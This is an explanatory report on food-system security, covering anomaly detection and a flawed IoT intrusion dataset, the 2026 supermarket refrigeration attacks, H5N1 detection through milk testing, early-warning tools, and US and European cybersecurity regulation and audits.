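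Suppose a thermometer in a cold store takes a reading every minute, and the readings average −20°C and typically vary by half a degree. Software that raises an alarm at four times the usual variation would do so at −18°C. But a freezer also warms whenever it defrosts itself, so this rule would cause several false alarms a day. Better software learns the daily pattern and treats a rise as suspicious only if it comes at an odd hour or lasts too long. The same method works for messages on a network. If a pump normally takes commands from one office computer during working hours, a command from an unfamiliar machine at 3 a.m. stands out.

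Someone has to choose how unusual activity must be before the software raises an alert. A more sensitive setting catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms from heatwaves, harvests and newly installed machines. If someone was already tampering with the system while the software was learning, it will treat the tampering as normal.

Researchers also often train a detector to distinguish normal from hostile network traffic using many labelled examples of each. Farms have recorded few attacks, so the examples usually come from a test laboratory, and their quality limits how well the detector works.

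### A test dataset that gave away the answers

Edge-IIoTset is a popular dataset that Ferrag and colleagues released in 2022. They recorded network traffic from real sensors, including soil-moisture and water-level probes, while carrying out 14 kinds of attack. Papers that use the dataset commonly report detectors that are more than 99% accurate.

*Provenance, Not Behaviour* (Galal, 2026) gives a reason to doubt those figures. Many messages lack certain fields, and the dataset marks a missing field with a zero. Its makers processed the normal and hostile recordings separately, and in four columns the zero came out as "0" in normal traffic and "0.0" in hostile traffic. Researchers who follow the dataset's preparation instructions treat these as two different categories. A program can then sort every message correctly by how the zero is written, without learning anything about attacks.

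Galal trained six common types of detector following the instructions, then again after making the zeros uniform and fixing some smaller problems. The scores below are macro-F1, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms and weights normal and hostile traffic equally. A perfect score is 1.

| Type of detector | Score with the original instructions | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|
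| Gradient boosting | 1.0000 | 0.9503 |
| Random forest | 1.0000 | 0.9343 |
| Decision tree | 1.0000 | 0.9271 |
| Small neural network | 0.99996 | 0.7858 |
| Logistic regression | 1.0000 | 0.7567 |
| Naive Bayes | 1.0000 | 0.6995 |

Naive Bayes is a crude method that ignores how different clues combine, so its perfect score was the clearest sign that something was wrong. Its corrected accuracy of 87% still overstates how well it performed, because a program that called every message in this part of the dataset an attack would have been right about 85% of the time.

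Galal doesn't claim that every earlier result is wrong, since some researchers may have left out the affected columns. But encoding the columns in another common way does not remove the flaw, so it probably affects many more papers than those that followed the instructions exactly.

The corrected scores for the best detectors are still respectable, but they may not hold up on a farm that buys new equipment. Galal rebuilt the dataset from the original recordings, with 1.28 million messages from five devices, and tested each detector on a device that was not in its training data. Most still performed well on an unfamiliar soil, water or acidity sensor. The fifth device used the kind of link that carries commands to pumps and valves. On that device, random forest scored 0.51 and logistic regression 0.49, where guessing scores 0.5. The best detector scored 0.82.

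The failure matters because controllers can flood a field or thaw a cold store. But the recordings contain only one such device, so the failure may be specific to it. They also contain very few examples of an intruder altering readings on their way to a controller. Galal considers this kind of attack the most serious for farms and an unsolved problem.

### A thousand false alarms a day

When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms, whether it monitors machinery or disease. Suppose a food plant's equipment sends 100,000 readings a day, of which 10 are hostile, and a detector catches 99% of hostile readings and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. Each day it would flag about 1,000 normal readings and about 10 hostile ones.

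- It catches 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 hostile readings, or about 10.
- It wrongly flags 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000 normal readings.

Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If each takes five minutes to check, the plant needs 84 hours of work a day, or eleven people on eight-hour shifts. In practice, staff would start ignoring the alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one normal reading in 10,000, a hundredth of its current rate.

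Attacks on machinery are easier to detect than disease in one way, because hostile readings tend to come close together and software can wait for several before it raises an alarm. The software could group the day's readings into 10,000 blocks of ten from the same device, and raise an alarm only if at least three in a block look suspicious. If normal readings are wrongly flagged at random, about one normal block a day will set off the alarm. If all ten hostile readings fall in one block, the software will almost certainly catch them.

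Grouping readings to reduce false alarms assumes that odd readings occur at random. It doesn't help when a muddy sensor or a failing fan produces them all afternoon, though an alarm about a failing fan is still useful.

Someone also has to be there to respond to alarms. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of about 15 hours to take over AISI's simulated company network, so a company that checked its alarms several times a day might have had a chance to interrupt it. A farm with no security staff might not check its alarms until milking stopped.

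### The warnings between the two waves of fridge attacks

Nobody needed a clever detector to foresee the second wave of fridge attacks. The French sabotage on 11 and 12 October was on the news, and ANSSI blamed elementary security failings, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés*. Three weeks passed before the attacks of 2 November, and retailers outside France had several warnings in that time:

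- On 13 October the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB) warned publicly that some refrigeration systems in the country were open to the same kind of attack.
- On 15 October Jones (2026), in *Thousands of refrigerator devices remain exposed following French cyberattack*, reported that the risk extended to industrial systems around the world.
- By 16 October the security company Approach Cyber had found about 700 exposed refrigeration controllers in Belgium, of which about 400 seemed to be running vulnerable software.
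- The CCB also scanned for such systems and sent warnings directly to the organisations running them, as El Baye (2026), in *Belgian supermarkets were warned of cyber risks*, reports.

More than 50 Belgian shops were still hit. One reason may be that some owners could not follow the CCB's advice to apply security updates, since most of the controllers involved in France no longer received any. Owners of those controllers had to take them off the open internet or replace them, which usually means paying a technician. It isn't certain that the Belgian shops had the same models, because investigators had not established the technical cause by 4 November.

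Eddy Willems, a Belgian security expert, told El Baye that franchising also slows down security measures at many Belgian supermarkets, because head office can't simply change the equipment in a shop that somebody else runs. His explanation fits the pattern at Delhaize, the chain with most of the affected Belgian shops, where the attack mainly hit small convenience formats, according to The Brussels Times' *Suspected cyberattack hits fridges and freezers at dozens of Belgian supermarkets* (2026).

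Companies may also not have known that the warning applied to them. Hamshou (2026) points out in *Les réfrigérateurs piratés dans les supermarchés prouvent que les services informatiques ignorent* that IT departments often don't know which devices are connected. A refrigeration contractor may have installed the controller ten years earlier, and if head office has no record of it, staff there won't know to check it.

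The CCB insists that its warnings limited the damage. Its spokesman, Michele Rignanese, said many people had told the agency that more supermarkets would have suffered without them. Those people can't know that, but the numbers give the claim some support. In Belgium, about 50 shops were hit, equal to 7% of the roughly 700 controllers that had been exposed. In France, about 700 sites were hit, equal to 38% of the 1,853 exposed devices that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had counted there in October. The comparison is rough because different companies did the counting, one shop can have several devices, and the November attackers may have been less thorough.

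France offers better evidence that owners can act. By early November the number of exposed French devices had fallen 83%, to 316, according to IntelFusions' *Over 5,000 fridge systems still exposed after store attacks* (2026). More than 5,000 devices from the same manufacturers remained reachable across all the countries Unit 42 scanned. Unit 42 cautions that an exposed device isn't necessarily running vulnerable software. But the contrast suggests that seeing hundreds of French shops throw away their stock persuaded French owners more than a warning persuaded owners elsewhere.

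On the night itself, ordinary temperature alarms were partly effective. Delhaize warned several managers at around 4 a.m. that their fridges were warming up. At its shop in Jette, in Brussels, staff who had come in for something else discovered the problem between 3 and 4 a.m. They noticed it within hours, but the shop still lost all the frozen food from 60 metres of freezers.

### From a sick animal to a public notice

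In the United States, a farmer who sees something odd in their animals normally calls a vet. If the vet suspects a disease that doesn't usually occur in the country, the vet reports it to state or federal officials, who send a specially trained vet to take samples. A state or university laboratory does the first tests. USDA's national laboratories confirm the result, and the department then announces it and notifies the World Organisation for Animal Health, which alerts other countries.

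Once a vet suspects the right disease, most of these steps take hours or days. Reaching that point can take much longer, as it did with bird flu in cattle.

In early 2024 dairy farmers in the Texas Panhandle noticed that some cows were eating less and giving less milk, which was thick and discoloured. Vets tested for the usual cattle diseases and found no explanation. They had little reason to suspect bird flu, which was spreading in wild birds and poultry but was not known to spread among cattle. Then cats that had drunk raw milk on the farms began to die, and cats were known to be vulnerable to the virus.

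Iowa State University's veterinary laboratory received samples from sick cows and two dead cats on 21 March, and USDA confirmed H5N1 four days later. Genetic analysis suggests that the virus had jumped from a wild bird to a cow around the turn of the year, so it had probably been spreading for two to four months, nearly all of it before the samples arrived.

The virus had also spread further than the official count suggested. In April the FDA tested 297 samples of dairy products from shops and found traces of the virus in about one in five, when USDA had confirmed it in only about three dozen herds. Pasteurisation had killed the virus, so the milk was safe. Processors mix milk from many farms, so one in five samples doesn't mean one in five herds were infected, but the result was hard to reconcile with only three dozen infected herds.

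AI that tracks each cow's eating and milk yield, like the kind Neethirajan describes, might have detected the illness a few days sooner, but I doubt it would have made the outbreak's hidden phase much shorter.

 The farmers already knew that their cows were ill, and what they lacked was a reason to test for the right virus.

### Testing the milk instead of the cow

USDA first responded by ordering farmers to test lactating dairy cows before moving them across state lines, effective 29 April 2024. In December 2024 it began a national programme that tests raw milk, including samples from the large silos at processing plants.

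Testing silos is efficient because one sample covers many farms. Suppose 1,000 farms supply 20 silos, with 50 farms to each, and one farm has the virus. Officials can find it with 70 tests instead of 1,000 by testing the 20 silos and then the 50 farms that supply the positive one. The method works for this virus because infected cows shed so much of it in their milk that tests detect it even after the milk is mixed with milk from other farms.

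More importantly, the milk-testing programme can find H5N1 bird flu before anyone suspects an outbreak. In January 2025, milk silo samples in Nevada led officials to herds with a different strain that had jumped separately from wild birds. In December 2025, the programme found the virus in a Wisconsin herd, and genetic analysis again pointed to a new jump from wildlife. In 2024, a similar jump had gone unnoticed for months.

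Milk testing covers only dairy herds and only infections that reach the milk, and laboratories find only what they test for. Nobody routinely collects a comparable daily sample from beef cattle or wheat fields.

### What the screwworm exercise found

More testing helps only if laboratories can keep up. On 14 January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's health office ran an exercise in El Paso, Texas, on New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of animals. In the scenario, the parasite arrived by three routes. More than 250 people from federal, state, local and tribal agencies had to coordinate the response and plan for knock-on effects.

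Grant told Congress that the exercise had exposed laboratory bottlenecks, effects on trade and a need to educate more of the people who might see the first cases. She gave no figures for the bottlenecks, so it isn't clear whether laboratories were short of staff, equipment or transport for samples.

Testing delays grow quickly when samples arrive faster than a laboratory can test them. If a laboratory can test 1,000 samples a day and 1,500 arrive each day, the backlog reaches 5,000 after ten days, and a new sample waits five days. Screwworm larvae feed for about a week before they drop to the ground and turn into flies, so a five-day wait uses up most of the time available to stop the next generation. A vet can treat the animal at once, but officials need to know where the parasite is before they can decide which herds to restrict.

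False alarms also add to laboratories' workload. An AI system that flagged possible cases on thousands of farms would give laboratories more samples to test, most of them from animals that were healthy or had an ordinary illness. Without more laboratory capacity, such a system could delay the confirmation of a real case.

### How well automated early warning has done

Google Flu Trends is a well-known example of monitoring that was fast but inaccurate. From 2008 it used people's searches to estimate flu levels faster than doctors' reports could. In 2014 Lazer and colleagues showed that it had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Projecting forward from official figures already a few weeks old would have been more accurate.

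Newer language models do well on a narrower task. Goodman and colleagues at the University of Maryland used one to read the notes from 13,494 emergency department visits in 2024 by patients with symptoms that could fit bird flu, looking for people who had been near animals that might carry the virus. The model flagged 76 patients, and staff took 26 minutes to narrow these to 14 with a recent, relevant exposure. Doctors had not tested any of the 14 for bird flu at the time, so nobody knows whether the model found a case. But it reduced more than 13,000 records to a list that one person could check quickly, which is much better than the thousand alarms in the machinery example.

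Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger published a larger test on food crises in 2023. They used deep learning to search 11.2 million news articles for phrases that tend to precede crises, then tried to predict food insecurity in districts of 21 countries between 2009 and 2020. Adding the news to models that used only conventional measures improved predictions substantially, up to 12 months ahead.

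The comparison is fair but has two weaknesses. It tested the model on past crises, which is easier than forecasting future ones. The model was also predicting official classifications of food insecurity, which analysts make partly by judgement. Analysts read the news too, so the model may have learned in part to predict their judgements.

The World Food Programme has a related tool that estimates current hunger in places where nobody has done a survey. Martini and colleagues reported in 2022 that their models could explain up to 81% of the variation between places in how many people were not eating enough. The tool does not forecast hunger, and because its models are trained on past patterns, they are likely to miss hunger with an unusual cause, such as an attack.

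Norton and Sachs expect attackers to try to fool these tools, but none was tested against such attempts. Attackers could easily mislead a model that reads the news by using AI to write false stories.

Forecasting models also need people to maintain them. The Department of Agriculture's Climate Hubs developed models that predict the risk of outbreaks of pests such as the southern pine beetle. According to GAO's *Agricultural Diseases And Pests* (2026), the hubs have lost staff and face planned funding cuts. GAO asked the department in April 2026 what effect the cuts were having but did not get an answer.

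### When the warning comes and the response does not

Suppose a disease starts on one farm and the number of infected farms doubles every week. If officials discover it after eight weeks and take two more to stop animals moving, it reaches about 1,000 farms. If they discover it two weeks sooner, or discover it at eight weeks and stop movement immediately, it reaches about 250. A day saved in detection limits the spread as much as a day saved in response, so it makes sense to save time wherever doing so is cheaper.

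Britain was slow both to detect foot and mouth disease in 2001 and to respond to it. When officials confirmed the disease on 20 February, at least 57 farms already had it. The government did not ban the movement of livestock until 23 February, and dealers kept moving sheep around the country in the meantime. Epidemiologists later judged that an immediate ban would have made the epidemic much smaller.

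Bird flu in cattle was detected slowly, and the response was even slower. After confirming the virus, USDA took five weeks to order testing of cows before interstate travel and more than eight months to begin national milk testing. The virus eventually reached more than 1,000 herds. Detecting it in January instead of March would have helped only if officials had been readier to act on a few sick herds than they were on dozens.

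Earlier warnings are also usually less certain, which gives officials a reason to wait. In Somalia, forecasters warned for months, starting in the second half of 2010, that drought was leading to a food crisis. Large-scale aid did not arrive until after the UN declared a famine in July 2011, and about 258,000 people died between October 2010 and April 2012. Armed groups and restrictions on aid contributed to the delay, and a better forecast would not have removed them.

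Deciding in advance what a warning will trigger can solve some of this. Before the 2020 floods in Bangladesh, the UN had agreed to release money as soon as forecasts passed a set level. When they did, it released $5.2 million within hours, and many families received about $53 each before the water peaked. During the flood, these families were 36% less likely to go a day without eating than similar families whom the programme had not reached in time.

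## Who protects the food system, and how well

Governments have planned much less for an attack on food than the UN had for flooding in Bangladesh, where it decided before the river rose who would release the money and on what forecast. Companies and farmers own nearly everything an attacker could damage, and the agencies that help them can mostly give advice but not orders.

### Who is responsible

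In the United States, USDA and the FDA jointly lead the protection of food and farming. Broadly, USDA handles farms, meat and poultry, and the FDA handles most other food. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Ownership, Control, and Influence (FOCI) Risks* lists the four kinds of risk the two agencies plan for: contamination or disruption, pests and disease, severe weather, and cybersecurity. CISA, the national cyber agency, advises companies in every sector, and the FBI investigates related crimes. The Department of Homeland Security's health office coordinates the department's defences against agroterrorism.

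If ransomware stopped a milk plant, its owner might deal with the FDA about the milk, the USDA about farms with nowhere to send their milk, CISA about the computers, and the FBI about the attackers. None of these agencies has general authority to require the plant to secure its network before an attack.

USDA launched its own strategy, the National Farm Security Action Plan, in July 2025. Matt Allen, who testified alongside Grant, told Congress that it aims to keep farmland from foreign adversaries, strengthen supply chains, end fraud in nutrition programmes, protect plant and animal health, put America first in USDA's programmes and secure research. The plan also covers critical infrastructure, including cyberattacks, but Allen left that out of his summary. The results he reported were an online portal where foreign owners declare their farmland and a new office for research security, neither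 of which would have stopped any of the known attacks on food companies.

The European Union sets minimum rules, but national cybersecurity agencies such as France's ANSSI and Belgium's CCB do most of the work of protecting the food system. In the United Kingdom, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs leads on food supply. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives companies advice, which they are not required to follow.

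### Which rules bind food companies

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US food defence rule (2016) | Food plants with sales above about $10 million a year | A written plan against deliberate contamination |
| US investor disclosure rule (2023) | Companies listed on the stock market | Public notice of a cyberattack within four working days of judging it serious |
| EU NIS2 directive (2022) | Medium and large food makers and wholesalers | Security measures, and a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours |
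| EU Cyber Resilience Act (2024) | Makers of connected products | Security updates and safe default settings, from December 2027 |
| UK Network and Information Systems Regulations (2018) | Energy, transport, health, water and some digital services | Security measures and incident reports |

American food rules were not written to deal with ransomware. The FDA's contamination rule might cover a hacker who could lower a pasteuriser's temperature, but it would not cover one who locked a company's ordering system. The USDA encourages meat plants to write food defence plans but does not require them.

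In 2022 Congress ordered CISA to write a rule that would make companies in critical sectors report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA's 2024 proposal covered only food companies too big to count as small businesses, so nearly all farms would have been exempt. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule.

The Farm and Food Cybersecurity Act would put duties on USDA, not on companies. The department would have to assess cyber risks to the sector every two years and run a crisis exercise every year for five years, according to PolicyRisk's *Farm and Food Cybersecurity Act of 2025*. The Cipher Brief's *America's Food Supply Has a Cyber Problem* reports that an earlier version authorised $1 million a year for this. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the current Senate bill in February 2025. WTFVote's *Farm and Food Cybersecurity Act of 2025*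 lists it as referred to committee with no recorded vote, and the House version is also in committee.

Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, as the 2024 version did when the last Congress ended. Congress could still put the same provisions into a farm bill, the package of farm law that it renews every few years. The Senate Agriculture Committee advanced one in September 2026, according to Southeast AgNET's *Agricultural Act of 2026 Advances* (2026).

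NIS2 is much stricter. It applies to food manufacturers and wholesalers that have at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. Managers must approve the security measures, and a food company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €7 million or 1.4% of its worldwide sales, whichever is higher. But NIS2 is a directive, so it works only through national laws. Governments had until October 2024 to pass them, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states, including France, that they had not finished. Some have acted since, including Germany, whose law took effect in December 2025. In January 2026 the Commission proposed changes to simplify compliance.

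Belgium was one of the first countries to put NIS2 into force, in October 2024, but Belgian shops still lost their frozen stock two years later. The directive's size thresholds probably explain part of this. Delhaize's head office is easily big enough to be covered, but many of the shops that lost stock were small convenience stores, and a franchisee with a dozen staff falls below the threshold.

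Britain has no equivalent for food. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update the 2018 regulations, reached the House of Commons in November 2025, and MPs approved it in principle in January 2026. As introduced, it would extend the regulations to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, but not to food companies. Ministers could add sectors later without a new act. The bill may help food companies indirectly by covering firms that manage their IT. M&S has said that the hackers who struck it in 2025 got in by impersonating someone to a third party.

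### What the auditors found

GAO published a review of the two American lead agencies' cybersecurity work on 19 November 2026. It found that they had only partly met, or not met, five of 16 requirements that Congress set in 2021, all five of them on information sharing and emergency preparedness.

According to GAO, USDA and the FDA had not run an exercise on a cyberattack against the food and agriculture sector since 2024, and they did not give CISA threat information in real time. The FDA had also not met a requirement to develop plans for food-related cyber emergencies (Beach, 2026, *GAO reports cyber threat problems at FDA and USDA*). The government can organise exercises for other threats, as it did for screwworm in El Paso.

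Both agencies blamed a lack of staff and money. Industry groups told GAO that turnover and layoffs in federal cybersecurity jobs had disrupted their work, and one group had lost its main contact. GAO interviewed only six private organisations, so these accounts suggest a problem but can't show how widespread it is.

GAO made three recommendations to the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent, and two to USDA. It asked the agencies to meet the remaining requirements and to work out whether they need more money or should move some from other work. Health and Human Services agreed. USDA disagreed with both recommendations and asked GAO to remove or redirect them, but GAO declined.

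That same week, on Monday 16 November, the part of USDA that pays farmers told staff about a security breach and shut down its mapping, payment and contracting systems, according to ABC News' *USDA hit with cyberattack* (2026). Some were still down on Friday. Ryan Marquardt of the Iowa Farmers Union said the outage came while farmers were selling grain, making loan payments and closing their books for the year. *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported that it was unclear who was responsible or whether they had taken data. The attack stopped payments rather than food supplies, but it shows why payment systems need backups as much as cold stores do.

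#### USDA's own AI

The USDA Office of Inspector General's May 2026 report, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, examined the security of 82 AI uses in operation at the department. Of these, 73 had never received an authorisation to operate, a senior official's decision to accept a system's risks after reviewing its security. Two of the nine authorised uses lacked the required records.

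A missing authorisation means that nobody responsible has checked the system. It doesn't prove that the system is insecure, and the inspectors did not report a breach. They also could not confirm that 82 was the right number, because the department compiles its list by asking staff once a year what they use.

The department had also missed a December 2025 deadline for a policy on generative AI and an April 2026 deadline for basic safeguards on its highest-risk AI uses. The inspectors selected eight uses that appeared to be high-risk and found no documented review of any of them. They attributed these problems to a decision to prioritize using AI over controlling it.

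This matters beyond the department because its uses of AI include spotting risks in supply chains, Government Executive reported. USDA's technology office accepted all four of the inspectors' recommendations. It promised a checklist for new AI purchases by June 2026 and a test for identifying high-risk uses by September. Revised policies and a security review for any AI before it is connected to the network are due by 31 December.

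The AI findings are part of a longer backlog at USDA. In January 2026, GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026) counted 17 earlier recommendations on computing and cybersecurity that the department had not carried out. Other agencies have fallen short too. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that when federal agencies assessed the risks of AI to each critical sector in 2024, none of the assessments fully covered the six basic steps GAO looked for.

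### Which protections have evidence behind them

Taking exposed refrigeration controllers off the open internet is the protection with the best evidence. Attackers got into the French shops through default passwords and direct internet connections, and French owners then cut the number of exposed devices by 83% within weeks. The November wave hit just over 100 sites across all countries, so it hit far fewer in France than the October wave did. Attackers may have preferred other countries, but a freezer is harder to tamper with when they can't reach its controller. Shops can keep their temperature alarms and remote repairs by putting the controller behind a firewall and a private connection.

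Replacing unsupported equipment makes sense because flaws accumulate in devices that nobody repairs, but the evidence for it is less direct. Most of the controllers in the French attack were discontinued models, but they also had default passwords, so it is unclear how much their age mattered. Replacement costs more and takes longer than installing a firewall, and it can leave more shops dependent on the same few suppliers.

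Switching to manual work has helped in several cyberattacks. UNFI and M&S both kept food moving this way, though with some waste and delay. Manual work is possible only if staff remember how to do the job and the building allows it, which a barn designed for milking robots does not. Backups also help, as JBS's quick recovery suggests.

Information sharing has a mixed record. Many Belgian owners did not or could not act on the CCB's warnings. In an older GAO review, ten agencies and offices in other sectors gave clear views of CISA's help with operational technology. Six reported good results and four had notable complaints, including that CISA shared information with owners ineffectively, according to CyberScoop's *CISA needs better workforce planning to handle operational technology risks, GAO says*. Real-time sharing between USDA, the FDA and CISA would help only if the agencies had information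 to share, and most food companies have no duty to tell them about an attack.

There is little public evidence on how well exercises protect the food system. They can expose gaps, as the screwworm exercise did, but nobody has published a comparison of food companies that rehearsed with similar ones that did not. The argument for them is their low cost. The $1 million a year in the earlier farm cybersecurity bill is about 0.3% of the sales that UNFI expected to lose from one attack.

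Spare stocks are the only measure on the list that works whatever causes the shortage, including a crop disease or a solar storm. A country with three months of grain in store can wait three months for a repair. Switzerland requires importers and other companies to keep several months' supply of staples such as grain, rice, sugar and cooking oil, and shoppers pay for it through slightly higher prices. Stocks do little for foods that spoil quickly, such as milk and salad. If many governments built up stocks at once, they would push up grain prices and hurt poor countries that import grain.

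Most food companies should probably disconnect exposed equipment first, then test their backups and practise working manually for a few days. Stockpiling staples is a job for governments, because no single miller earns enough from a rare disaster to justify filling a silo in preparation.

### Who pays, and why small firms lag

Owners pay for nearly all of these measures, and for some of them it isn't worth it.

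An attack in October 2026 hit about 7% of French supermarkets and cost each perhaps €43,000. If such an attack came once every ten years, a shop's chance of being hit would average 0.7% a year, and its expected loss would be about €300 a year. If a technician charged €400 to put the controller behind a firewall, and this removed most of the risk, the shop would recover the money in under two years. If a new refrigeration control system cost €8,000 and lasted ten years, the shop would spend €800 a year to avoid an expected loss of €300, so it would make sense to keep the old one.

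The shopkeeper's calculation leaves out other people's losses. Suppliers lose orders, insurers pay claims, firefighters have to respond, and each successful attack encourages more. No single owner has a reason to pay to prevent the rare attack that hits thousands of shops at once.

Security is harder for small food companies to afford because much of its cost is fixed. A specialist who costs $120,000 a year takes up 0.012% of sales at a company that sells $1 billion of food, but 1.2% at one that sells $10 million. If the smaller company's profit is 2% of sales, the specialist costs 60% of that profit. Small firms therefore rely on whoever installed their equipment, and the installer may have no contract to keep it secure.

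The Food and Ag-ISAC wrote a guide for these firms in 2026. According to HSToday's *New Cybersecurity Guide Targets Rising Threats to Food and Agriculture SMBs*, it sets out ten low-cost measures, such as backups, staff training and a second proof of identity at login. The guide also warns that attackers automatically scan companies of every size for weaknesses, which fits Daigle and Odd's argument about small farms. CISA also offers help, including scans of a company's internet-facing systems. But owners have to know about this help and find time to use it.

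### The case against more regulation

Opponents of new rules have good arguments. Fixed compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, so rules can drive them to sell to larger ones, and a more concentrated industry is easier to disrupt with a single attack. Rules that list particular measures go out of date, and AI may make this happen faster. Companies that fear a fine may tell the authorities less. Belgium lost frozen food despite having NIS2. A department that let 73 of its AI systems run without its own security approval is also a questionable choice to inspect other organizations' systems.

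American water utilities have already opposed federal cybersecurity requirements. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspect public water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two associations of water utilities joined the case. They said the policy exceeded the agency's powers and would burden small utilities. A court suspended it, and the agency withdrew it that October. In November hackers linked to Iran took over exposed controllers at several American water utilities. Many of the controllers were probably still using default passwords.

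The withdrawn policy might not have prevented that, since inspectors visit most water systems only about every three years. But the same weakness let intruders into French fridges three years later, despite repeated free advice to fix it. Years of voluntary advice on this problem have mostly failed.

Mandatory reporting of attacks is the easiest new duty to defend because it would cost companies little, fill the gap in the statistics on small victims, and have the support of some executives. Archie Norman, the chairman of M&S, told MPs in July 2025 that he supported a duty to report and believed two large British companies had recently suffered serious attacks without reporting them. The rule would have to prevent reports from being used against the companies that file them, or companies would disclose as little as possible.

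Putting the duty on equipment makers and installers answers the objection about small firms, because one company that maintains hundreds of shops' fridges can change hundreds of passwords. From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to sell connected products with safe default settings and supply security updates, usually for at least five years. Britain already bans default passwords, but only on consumer products, so its law covers a smart fridge in a kitchen but not the controller for a supermarket's freezers. Such laws apply only to new products, so a controller that a supermarket installed in 2026 could stay in use for twenty years without meeting the new rules.
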